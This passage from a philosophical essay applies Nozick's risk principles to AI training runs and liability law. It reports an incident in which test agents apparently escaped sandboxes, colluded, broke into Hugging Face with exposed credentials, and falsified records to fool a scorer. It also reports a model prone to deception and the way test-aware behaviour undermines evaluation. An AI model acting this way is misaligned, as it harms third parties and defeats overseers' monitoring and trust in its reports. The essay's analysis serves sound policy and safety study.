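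A developer might also offer everybody a share of the wealth that a successful model would create. People might benefit from this, but the company would pay only out of the resulting profits, so the promise would deter it much less than having to pay today.

A follower of Rothbard would reject Soares's argument at the start. Rothbard allowed force only against palpable, immediate and direct threats, and the threat from a training run is vague and lies in the future. The delay is a poor reason to ignore the threat, since anyone may put out a fuse that will take ten years to burn. The vagueness is a more serious problem, because if nobody can say how a company's work would hurt people, a court has little to examine, and officials could stop almost any business by calling it dangerous. Yet people living below a cracked dam need only evidence that it is weak, even if they don't know where it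 will break. The Rothbardian has a good case against a ban that rests on speculation alone, but a much weaker one if there is similar evidence of danger from AI. He also cannot tell people to move somewhere safer when the danger covers the whole planet.

### Ordinary acts that risk other people's lives

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker argues that anyone who opposes AI development because of rights or duties will find it hard to avoid hypocrisy. We might run someone over while driving to work, or give a friend the flu by talking to him. Someone playing outside might even catch a disease that ends up killing everyone. We permit these activities, so risking other people's deaths cannot always be wrong. If opponents reply that AI is much riskier, Decker says, they are arguing about numbers and have conceded consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of our acts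 make them right or wrong.

His examples show that a ban on all risk would be absurd, as Nozick recognised. But caring about the size of a risk does not make someone a consequentialist. A person may think it wrong to expose a stranger to a one in ten chance of death even to save two people, and harmless to expose him to a one in a billion chance for the sake of a pleasant drive. Her judgment depends on the size of the risk, but she is not trying to produce the best total outcome.

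Apart from the amount of risk, driving differs from AI development in whether the risks are mutual and whether victims could be compensated. Most drivers expose one another to similar dangers, and in many countries they must carry insurance. This fits the arrangement Nozick took from Charles Fried, in which people allow each other to impose the normal risks of life. But very few of the people an AI company might endanger could train a comparable model themselves. Decker could answer that airlines fly over people who never travel by air, and we do not ground them for it. That is a good reason not to rely on reciprocity alone. But an airline's worst accident would destroy a few streets, and the airline or its insurers could pay to rebuild them and support the families of the dead, whereas a developer that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

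Decker also believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects the average person to find such a trade crazy, even at a one per cent risk. Both are guessing, and a company that wanted to rely on people's agreement would have to ask them.

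## Could a training run do harm without a further wrong decision?

A powerful AI model might hurt people in at least four ways. It could do damage while its developer is training it, testing it or using it in-house. The developer could release a model that it should have kept internal. Outsiders could misuse a model that is safe when used honestly. Or the developer could use the model to dominate everyone else. Some of these harms depend on a choice nobody has made yet, so the further-decision test may rule out some objections to a training run but not others.

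The answer also depends on how strict a principle we apply. Under the weakest of Nozick's three, others may step in as soon as someone acts on a wrong decision or does something that is dangerous even without a further wrong decision. Under the strictest, they must wait until that person's last clear chance to turn back.

### Harm before anyone releases the model

It is hard to see how learning to predict text could injure anyone by itself. But later in training, developers often have the model work as an agent, which means it carries out long tasks on a computer.

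In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. To test how well its models could attack software, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards that its public products have. According to OpenAI's later technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated computers without free access to the internet. They got out, found login details that others had left exposed online, and used them between 11 and 13 July to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they took credentials, some internal data and private code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

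OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

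Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". If everyone at OpenAI had sworn never to harm another company, the agents would still have broken in. Starting the tests was like spinning Nozick's roulette wheel in that harm could follow without anyone making a further wrong decision.

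But OpenAI's staff did make decisions along the way. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the tests, and the people on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service, and the next day staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They repaired the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

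If each of these was a further decision, perhaps starting the tests was harmless in itself. Nozick's footnote about reaffirming old decisions gives a reason not to count some of them as further decisions. An engineer who glances at a run on an ordinary morning and leaves it alone is only reaffirming the company's decision to start it. This is harder to say about 27 June, when staff had new facts and could have stopped the tests. The restart on 7 July looks like a new decision on any view, since the tests had stopped and somebody had to start them again.

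But the test concerns decisions to do wrong, not mistakes. The staff on call did not choose to let agents attack anybody, and OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know how much the agents' messages mattered. They may have been careless. But if a later careless decision were enough to protect the earlier act from restraint, the test would protect almost every hazardous business, because most industrial accidents involve a later mistake. A firm could store explosives beside a school so long as they would go off only if a night watchman misread a gauge. It makes more sense to count the mistakes people can be expected to make as part of the danger of the earlier act.

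A manager who knew that agents were breaking into another company and let them continue for the sake of the results would be making a new wrong decision. Nobody could have prohibited the tests beforehand merely because a manager might do that. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under rules like these, letting a run continue after an alarm becomes a deliberate choice by a particular person.

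Under the weakest principle, others may therefore prohibit a run that could do harm in this way if it makes a serious boundary crossing likely enough. The strictest principle is harder to apply, because the last clear chance to stop has to be clear to somebody. OpenAI was not using its system for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. It found afterwards that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so there was a chance to stop that nobody saw. Agents had also begun to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, all of it on a small scale and apparently aimed at the scorer rather than human staff.

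If nobody monitors a training run, the developer's last clear chance to prevent harm is arguably when it starts the run, just as someone who sends a driverless lorry down a hill cannot brake it later. On that reading, even the strictest principle would let others prohibit an unmonitored run, but a developer that watched closely and could stop at any time would be free to begin. Developers therefore have a good reason to monitor their runs, but outsiders get little protection from a developer that does, since they would have to learn within hours that it was about to let its last chance pass.

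Careless testing may explain part of the break-in, which happened in a test of hacking skills with safeguards turned off. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public product. But the behaviour first appeared in training runs in May. In one of them, an agent that could not find a file it needed used a stranger's exposed login to look for it on Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common over the course of a training run, and that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating.

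Using a stranger's login without permission is a boundary crossing, though a tiny one. So a training run has already crossed a boundary without anyone at the company making a wrong decision. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the events in training or OpenAI's decisions about stopping, so OpenAI's own account is the only evidence about them. That account is embarrassing to the company, so it is unlikely to overstate what went wrong.

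### Harm that depends on release

Suppose instead that a model can do no damage inside the laboratory but would do a great deal outside it. If the company were certain never to release it recklessly, training it would endanger nobody. Under the weakest principle, others may stop the run only if the company plans it as a step toward a reckless release.

Many developers announce their next model while they are still training it. They plan to release it and don't intend any wrong, but a plan may be wrong even if the planner sees nothing wrong with it. The man who parks outside the pub meaning to drive home drunk may believe that he drives well after six pints, but his plan would still endanger others.

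Whether training can do harm without a further wrong decision depends on how firmly the developer has already decided on a release that would in fact wrong people. One developer might announce that it will publish its weights on 1 March whatever its tests show. If it would be wrong to publish such a powerful model regardless of the results, the developer has already made the wrong decision, and training carries it out. The developer is like a country that has announced it will attack once its army is ready. Another developer might say that it will release the model only if the tests go well. That developer has yet to make the decision that matters, so its announcement does not make training a step in carrying out a wrong decision. OpenAI describes its own tests in roughly this way, as a means of deciding which safeguards a model needs before release.

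Real companies may fall somewhere between these two. A promise to test first means little if the company sets tests that its models cannot fail, has taken orders for the product and has never held a model back. Its later decision to release would then look more like reaffirming an old decision than making a new one. Outsiders would have to judge this from the company's conduct, and some would get it wrong.

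Under the strictest principle, others may not interfere until the last clear chance to reverse the release. A company that only sells access can still withdraw the model after the public has started using it, so its last chance may come then. With open weights, the last chance is the moment before publication, so others could step in earlier, but still not as early as the training run.

A rule about release would also have done nothing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack.

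### Bank alarms and open weights

A developer might also release a model for honest use, and someone else might misuse it. OpenAI expects open-source models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. In such cases, the harm depends on a wrong decision by someone the developer does not control.

Nozick's example of this is a person who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems (p. 127). Publishing them would hurt no one if every reader were certain never to rob a bank, so the first version of his principle protects the publisher. He adds that if any such acts may be prohibited, the clearest candidates are those whose only possible purpose is to help wrongdoers. But he wonders whether there are any, since we can always imagine "an eccentric with legitimate though odd reasons" (p. 128). For example, a retired locksmith might collect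 alarm diagrams as a hobby.

Nozick then drops the question. He is interested in acts such as joining a protective agency, where any wrong would depend on a later decision by the same person, and his later wording is narrower as a result. Even the weakest of the three principles forbids people to prohibit an act merely because it makes "the agent himself" more likely to do wrong later. It does not settle what they may do about an act that makes wrongdoing easier for others, so it may or may not protect the publisher of the alarm plans.

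Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing the alarm plans, because in both cases publishers release something they cannot take back, and others decide how to use it. The developer has the better claim in one respect, because it needs no eccentric reason to publish. Scientists can study a model whose weights they have, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. If Nozick would tolerate publishing the alarm plans, he should be more willing to tolerate publishing weights, which have many honest uses.

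Two differences count against the developer. A bank that learns of the publication can change its alarm, but a town cannot quickly change how vulnerable its people are to a new disease. A thief who has the plans must still carry out the robbery himself, whereas a capable agent can do much of the work for its user. In July the agents found software weaknesses that the software's makers had not known about. Someone who wants to attack a company but lacks the skill might need only a model like that and the money to run it.

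A published model might also do harm while working for an honest user, for instance by breaking into another company's computers to finish an ordinary task. No outsider would then have decided to do wrong, so publishing the weights would be dangerous in the same way as starting the July tests.

If the only danger is misuse, the weakest principle gives no good ground for stopping a training run. It doesn't settle whether publishing the weights may be stopped, except where the developer wants the misuse to happen, as the gang leader wanted the shopkeeper beaten. The strictest principle protects both training and publication, because the misuser makes the last wrong decision and only he may be stopped. That would be very hard to accept if one misuser could kill a million people.

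English law treats misuse similarly, with exceptions. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, published a non-binding statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the panel compared AI developers to a knife manufacturer, who presumably knows that some buyers may stab people. The manufacturer is not generally liable, because the criminal's independent decision probably breaks the chain of causation. The panel considers AI developers likewise unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

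The exception about power to prevent is hard to apply to open weights. A developer that has published a model's weights has no power to stop a later crime, but only because it gave that power up. A court that applied the exception would presumably have to decide whether giving it up was reasonable.

### A developer that might seek power

Finally, a developer might use its model to dominate other people, perhaps by taking over its rivals' computers or a government's. Training such a model is like a country's decision to arm. A company may want the most capable model for ordinary commercial reasons, or because it fears what a competitor would do with one, just as a country may buy tanks because it fears its neighbours.

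Under the weakest principle, nobody may stop the training run merely because the company would later be tempted to abuse its strength. Others may stop it, however, if the founders are training the model in order to seize power. Under the strictest principle, even people with proof of the plot would have to wait for the founders' last clear chance to call it off.

Outsiders will seldom have such proof, and the founders' sincerity may not help much. Nozick observes that each of us can be surer of his own peaceful intentions in the dominant position than of anyone else's. He then refers to Lord Acton, the historian who warned that power corrupts, and wonders whether anyone can be even reasonably confident about himself (p. 125). A founder may honestly promise never to misuse a model and break the promise three years later. The further-decision test still protects him, because it depends on whether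 he has decided to do wrong, not on how likely he is to do so.

The comparison with arming holds only while people control the weapon. Tanks cannot start a war unless someone decides to use them. If an AI system took control of other people's computers without any order from the company, training would have led to harm without any further decision by the founders, and their good intentions would be irrelevant.

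### When the system seems to choose

All this assumes that the July agents made no decisions of the kind the test is about. A developer could dispute that, because the agents' records look much like those of people making decisions. One agent observed that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon joined in, and their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

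Nozick's first principle protects an act that is harmless "without a further major decision to commit wrong" (p. 127), but it does not specify whose decision. If the agents really decided to do wrong, OpenAI could argue that the tests were harmless until they did. If the agents were only mechanisms set in operation, this argument would fail, because the break-in would follow from the launch just as where the ball lands follows from the spin of the wheel.

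So the more a product resembles a person, the more the test would protect the company that made it. It would let others stop a firm from starting a simple computer virus, but not from starting a system that could tell right from wrong and might choose wrong. This can't be right, because a system that plans is usually more dangerous than one that doesn't.

Nozick's later wording avoids this result because it mentions only decisions by the person who acts. The result also does not follow from the best reason for having the test, which is that it protects a person's own chance to refuse to do wrong. Stopping a training run because of what the model may do does not take that chance from the developer, who will have no say when the model acts, or from the model, which does not yet exist.

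Cases where people act through others who can choose help test this answer. For Nozick, a commander who orders an attack has done his part, as the gang leader had, even though his soldiers could still refuse (p. 127).

But the July agents were not ordered to attack Hugging Face, so a closer comparison is a commander who posts hungry, undisciplined troops to guard a warehouse in a friendly town and then sends their officers home. The troops loot the shops. We would blame the commander even though he never told them to loot and every one of them could have held back, and the townspeople would have had good reason to object to the posting. How much we blame him depends on what he knew about the troops. By 7 July OpenAI knew that someone or something in its tests had seized control of a service it was only supposed to use. Its test set also put strong pressure on the agents. Its models had never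 solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

An army can also court-martial looters, and fear of this deters some soldiers. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein doubt that threats would work as well on a human-level AI system whose goals differ from its owner's, because it would already expect the owner to shut it down. If they are right, there is even more reason to focus on the people who start the system.

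The keeper of a dangerous animal is a simpler case. Nobody thinks a keeper is relieved of responsibility because a leopard in some sense chose when to jump the fence. An animal's intelligence makes the keeper's duty heavier, since a chimpanzee that can work a latch needs a more secure cage than an animal that can't. Lawyers have drawn on related ideas for AI. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that, in the UK panel's view, developers could be liable where they have created a "source of danger". *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes an American doctrine under which people who carry out unusual, highly risky activities must pay for foreseeable harm even if they took reasonable care.

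A developer could answer that a leopard has no idea of right and wrong, whereas some of the July agents stated the ethical objection. A parent would be a better comparison for the developer. Parents create people who can do wrong, and they shape their children's characters for years. Yet nobody may forbid a couple to have a son because some sons become burglars, and if he commits burglary as an adult, the responsibility is his own.

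But parents have much less control than developers. They cannot choose a child's character by rewarding millions of attempts at a task, make a thousand copies of him, or switch him off in the middle of a burglary. They also have to watch him while he is too young to govern himself. A couple who let a destructive four-year-old loose in a glass shop could not excuse themselves by saying that he had chosen to throw a vase.

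The grown son's independence also comes with rights. His parents may not own him, sell his labour or kill him. A developer that tried to avoid liability by calling its model a person responsible for its own wrongs would also have to grant it a person's rights. On Nozick's theory, altering, copying or deleting the model without its consent would then presumably be a boundary crossing, and the company would do these things every day.

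Salib and Goldstein would give human-level AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can, because they think trade would reduce the risk of conflict with people. They also consider placing legal duties on such systems directly. Under such a law, a system might pay for the harm it did out of its own funds, and the comparison with a grown child would be more convincing. But Nozick's remark that responsibility is not a bucket would still apply, so the system might share the blame without making its developer any less to blame.

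### Intervening acts in law

Courts have long had to decide whether a later act by someone else, called an intervening act, frees an earlier actor from liability. A developer might argue that a self-learning system is so unpredictable that its conduct should count as an intervening act.

The UK panel rejects this in most cases. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, which is the opposite of the odd result that the wording of Nozick's first principle seemed to produce.

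The panel's reason is partly practical. Freshfields explains that autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions than ordinary malfunctions are, which might suggest that they break the chain of causation. But an AI system is not a legal person, so if they did, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. A critic could fairly object that this reason is only a way to find someone who can pay. The examples of the commander and the keeper support the same conclusion, though, and no one blames them merely for having money.

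Legislators have moved in the same direction. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to the think tank interface, a 2024 British law on self-driving vehicles exempts the person in charge of a car from criminal liability for damage it causes while driving itself, and makes the manufacturer or software developer responsible for how it drives.

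The answer then depends largely on what the developer could have foreseen, which in turn depends on how precisely we describe the harm. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would raid Hugging Face for clues about a scorer. But some agents had already left their isolated computers and used systems without permission in May, so a harm described in those more general terms was easier to foresee. The more general description seems fairer to Hugging Face, which suffered the same loss whatever the agents' reason was. If the description is too general, though, every harm becomes foreseeable, because anyone can predict that software will sometimes go wrong.

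Abungu (2026) tries to deal with this for injuries caused by autonomous agents in the United States. Judges may now examine the facts of each case closely when deciding whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care. Abungu proposes that they decide this by clear categories that favour victims, and examine the facts closely only when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was linked closely enough to the injury. This would make it easier for victims to bring claims, but developers would still not be liable for every remote consequence.

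*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to the harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen them. It therefore distinguishes between a system used purely as a tool, one that plans jointly with its user, and one that drifts into harm on its own. The further-decision test can be applied to each. If a burglar uses a model purely as a tool, the harm depends on his decision, and the developer is in the same position as the person who published the alarm plans. If the burglar and the model plan the burglary together, he has still decided to do wrong, but the developer's product has supplied some of the thinking. If the system drifts into harm while doing honest work, no human has made a wrong decision after the developer started or released it.

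These legal rules determine who pays after harm has happened. A court that ordered OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face would not be deciding that anyone may stop the next training run. However, the rules do support treating what a system does by itself as a result of the developer's own completed act. For Nozick, the further-decision test would then no longer protect the developer, but prohibiting the act would still require showing that it is dangerous enough.

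## How likely must the harm be, and can anyone tell?

Even when an act could do harm without anyone making a further wrong decision, Nozick lets others prohibit it only if the harm is likely enough. He found no principled way to set that threshold. Even if he had, someone would still have to estimate the danger from a particular man or training run to apply it.

### A limit on expected harm

A single cutoff probability would not work for every harm, since a one in fifty chance of a scratch matters far less than a one in fifty chance of death. Nozick therefore considers a rule under which the cutoff falls as the harm gets worse (pp. 74–75). The expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by a measure of its severity. Under this rule, an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to him reaches a fixed value, the same for all acts. If the value were $100, a one in ten chance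 of doing him $1,000 of damage would reach it, and so would a one in a hundred chance of doing $10,000.

If the value is set at the smallest harm that violates rights when it is certain to happen, even tiny risks of death will violate rights. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny is enough to violate a person's rights. Suppose we value a death at $10 million. A cent is a billionth of that, so any act with a one in a billion chance of killing someone violates that person's rights. A motorist who has a one in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist he overtakes is ten times over the limit.

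Raising the limit doesn't help. A limit of $100 would allow people to impose any risk of death below one in 100,000, so most motorists could keep driving. But it would also allow a thief to take $99 from a stranger's wallet without violating his rights. We could set one limit for harms that are certain and another for risks, but the penny example helps us set only the limit for certain harms, and the limit for risks would be as arbitrary as before.

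The rule also ignores how a danger is spread. Compare a factory that is certain to kill eight people, chosen at random from the world's eight billion, with an experiment that has a one in a billion chance of killing everybody. Each person's risk of death is one in a billion in both cases, so the rule must treat them alike. But some people would close the factory and allow the experiment, while others would do the reverse because they think the end of humanity is so much worse than eight deaths.

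In a footnote, Nozick suggests that it may be a mistake to start from probability (p. 75). Probabilities vary continuously, so a line anywhere between zero and one will look arbitrary. A better theory might begin with considerations he calls "perpendicular" to probability. It might still draw a line, but for an independent reason. For example, it might permit any risk no greater than the ones people already accept from each other on the roads. Or it might sort acts in some other way, forbidding one while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He adds that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of either kind.

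Nozick's own further-decision test sorts acts in this second way. But it only rules out prohibiting some acts, and it sets no limit for the rest.

### How well can anyone predict violence?

In 1966, a United States Supreme Court ruling accidentally set up a large test of psychiatrists' predictions. New York had kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane for years after his sentence expired, and the Court held that the state had denied him equal protection of the law. The state then moved 967 patients from its maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals, which later released some of them. Two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous. Steadman and others studied these patients and concluded that the psychiatrists had been wrong about roughly four for each one they got right, as he recounts in *From Dangerousness to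 Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (2000).

The researchers also looked for anything that could have identified the violent patients in advance. In one sample, 98 patients reached the community and 14 of them later assaulted someone. The best predictors were being under 50 and having a fairly serious criminal record. Thirty-six patients had both, and 11 of these were violent, compared with only 3 of the other 62. Detaining all 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but it would also have confined 25 people who hurt nobody. Counting the 3 violent patients it missed, this rule would have made 28 mistakes, twice as many as predicting that none of the 98 would be violent. It would probably have done worse on new patients, because the researchers chose it after they knew the results. The patients were also mostly middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in hospital, so their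 behaviour is a poor guide to that of younger offenders.

Since the late 1980s, assessors have mostly used structured tools, which rate a person on a set list of factors. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) tested nine common tools by combining 73 samples from 13 countries. The samples covered 24,847 people, followed for about four years on average. Assessors using the tools designed to predict violence had rated 92 per cent of the people who later committed it as moderate or high risk, along with 64 per cent of those who did not. In the typical sample, 41 per cent of the people with those ratings became violent, compared with 9 per cent of those rated low-risk.

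These tools are therefore much better at finding people who are safe to release than at finding people who are dangerous. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using these tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

A newer review gives little sign of improvement. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers 50 studies of 10,460 people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. The main measure of accuracy was the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The four tools with enough sizeable independent studies scored between 64 and 72 per cent for violent reoffending. The median for violence tools in the 2012 review was 72 per cent, though the two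 reviews covered different populations.

Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only one study had checked whether people with, say, a predicted 30 per cent chance of violence were violent about 30 per cent of the time. Nearly all the studies relied on official records of new offences, so some people who counted as harmless may have been violent without getting caught, which would make the tools look worse than they are.

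One project Steadman describes reduced this problem by also questioning the patients and people who knew them. His team sorted 939 psychiatric patients into groups using a branching series of questions. In the most dangerous group, 53 per cent were violent within 20 weeks of leaving hospital, a high rate, but nearly half hurt nobody in that time.

### Why most of the people detained would be harmless

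Where violence is rare, most of the people a more accurate test flagged would still be harmless. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people would commit a violent offence if left free, and a test is right 80 per cent of the time about both offenders and harmless people. It would flag 80 of the 100 offenders and 180 of the 900 harmless people. If the authorities detained everyone the test flagged, they would leave 20 offenders free and hold 260 people, 69 per cent of whom would never have hurt anyone.

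The problem gets worse as offenders become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 would offend, the same test would flag 8 of them along with 198 harmless people. Violence was fairly common in the samples Fazel and colleagues collected for the violence tools, at a median rate of 32 per cent. If those tools worked equally well in a group where one person in ten would offend, they would flag 92 offenders and 576 harmless people in every thousand.

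A person flagged by the 80 per cent test has a 31 per cent chance of offending, three times the average for the group. That is enough for preventive detention as Nozick describes it, which requires only a probability "significantly higher than normal" (p. 142), but the person is still more likely than not to be harmless. Criminal courts aim for much greater certainty. Taken literally, the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted means that a court should convict only when it is at least 91 per cent sure. To reach that level in the group of 1,000, a test that caught 80 of the offenders would have to clear more than 99 per cent of the harmless people.

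Errors on this scale are a strong reason to oppose preventive detention, at least as a general policy, even for someone who finds Nozick's further-decision test too absolute. They are a weaker objection to mild restraints. Asking 260 people to report to an official once a week would needlessly inconvenience 180 of them, but many people would accept that to keep watch on 80 who were going to attack someone. Steadman describes researchers moving in this direction. They used to ask whether a patient was dangerous, and they now ask how great the risk is, under what conditions, and how closely to supervise him.

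### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nobody can calculate error rates like these for AI catastrophes, because none have happened. There is a record of smaller incidents, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI itself treated one of them, the July break-in at Hugging Face, as a sign of growing risk. But that break-in killed nobody, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often AI systems will kill millions.

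Anyone who wants a number has to rely on forecasters' judgment. The latest estimates come from a survey in May and June 2026, reported in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who have proved unusually accurate at short-term prediction). Its members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

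The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 per cent chance, the median expert 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. An error in a power grid's control system could kill people without anyone deciding to do wrong, but many cyberattacks would depend on an attacker's decision.

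Earlier exercises found wider disagreement about the worst outcomes. *Forecasting Existential Risks* compared the forecasts of experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent. For AI alone, the figures were 12 and about 2 per cent. In 2023, researchers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

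A low estimate of the risk is not always a reason to leave developers alone, because the estimate may assume that protective rules will be made. Some members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt such rules first. Their doubt is therefore not a reason to forgo the rules.

These forecasts also cover the whole world over decades, while a ban applies to particular training runs. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, and a thousand large training runs share that danger equally. Each run then has a one in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and gives each of us a one in 100,000 chance of dying in it. If a death is valued at $10 million, the expected harm to each person is $100, which just reaches a limit of $100. If the overall chance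 is 2 per cent, the expected harm falls to $20, well below that limit but still 2,000 times a limit of one cent. Real runs would not share the danger equally, since the runs that produced the most capable models would presumably carry more of it. But a legislature that had only forecasts to go on could allow or forbid the same run, depending on which experts it believed and which limit it chose.

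### Evidence about a particular system

Tests of a particular model are often more useful. Some measure what the model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

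Alignment tests instead examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

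These results are evidence about a product. They support holding the model back even if everybody at OpenAI is honest and careful, just as a failed crash test is a reason not to sell a car whatever we think of the manufacturer.

Testers can also learn things about a model that no psychiatrist could learn about a patient. They can run thousands of copies of it in the same situation and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a man just out of prison. If a model fails, its developer can retrain it and test it again. Steadman notes that one of the best-known violence tools relies on fixed facts about a person's past. A man it rates as dangerous can give up drinking, find a job and make peace with his enemies without improving his score.

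Tests for dangerous models would also produce mostly false alarms if such models were rare. If one model in a hundred were dangerous, a test that was right 80 per cent of the time would wrongly fail about 25 safe models for each dangerous one it caught. But a false alarm does much less harm to a developer, who loses money and time while investigating a harmless model, than to a harmless man who loses a year of his life in detention.

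Test results can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the July agents went to great lengths to fool an automatic scorer. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failure is of danger, at least when the failure is something the model was seen doing.

The results may also come too late to justify stopping the run that produced the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) lists alignment testing under internal deployment and keeping models in isolated environments under the earlier research stage. However, a developer can test a model partway through training and learn something from its predecessors. Jackson notes that OpenAI had recently paused development of some models over concerns like those about GPT-6.1 Astra. Such findings could justify stopping one run, but they would be weak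 evidence about a competitor's run that used different methods.

### Who should have to prove what?

Forecasts and tests often won't show clearly how dangerous a run is, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Nozick associates a free society with a presumption in favour of liberty, under which people may act as long as they don't harm others in specified ways (p. 78). This suggests that anyone who wants to restrain a developer must first show that its work is dangerous.

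But Nozick does not think the public's ignorance is enough to decide the question in favour of liberty. He asks why an epileptic driver who would never have hurt anyone, but whom nobody can identify as harmless in advance, should "bear the full burden of our inability" (p. 79). He uses compensation to divide that burden. His rule that nobody may punish before making sure of guilt goes further, because it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to punish.

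The burden of proof has to lie with those who want to confine a man just out of prison. He cannot prove that he will never hit anyone, because that depends on choices he has yet to make, and if he had to prove it, he might never be released.

A developer is more like the man who punishes by reading tea leaves. It is about to do something that may endanger others, who cannot check its methods. It also holds nearly all the evidence, including the model, the test results and the records of what its agents have done. If the public had to prove the danger without this evidence, a developer could protect itself by not looking for problems, and if it had to stop only when its tests went badly, it would have a reason to run fewer tests.

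No developer can prove that a training run is perfectly safe, any more than a motorist can prove that he will never hit a cyclist. Requiring such proof would ban training altogether, and delay also harms people, such as patients who must wait longer for a new medicine.

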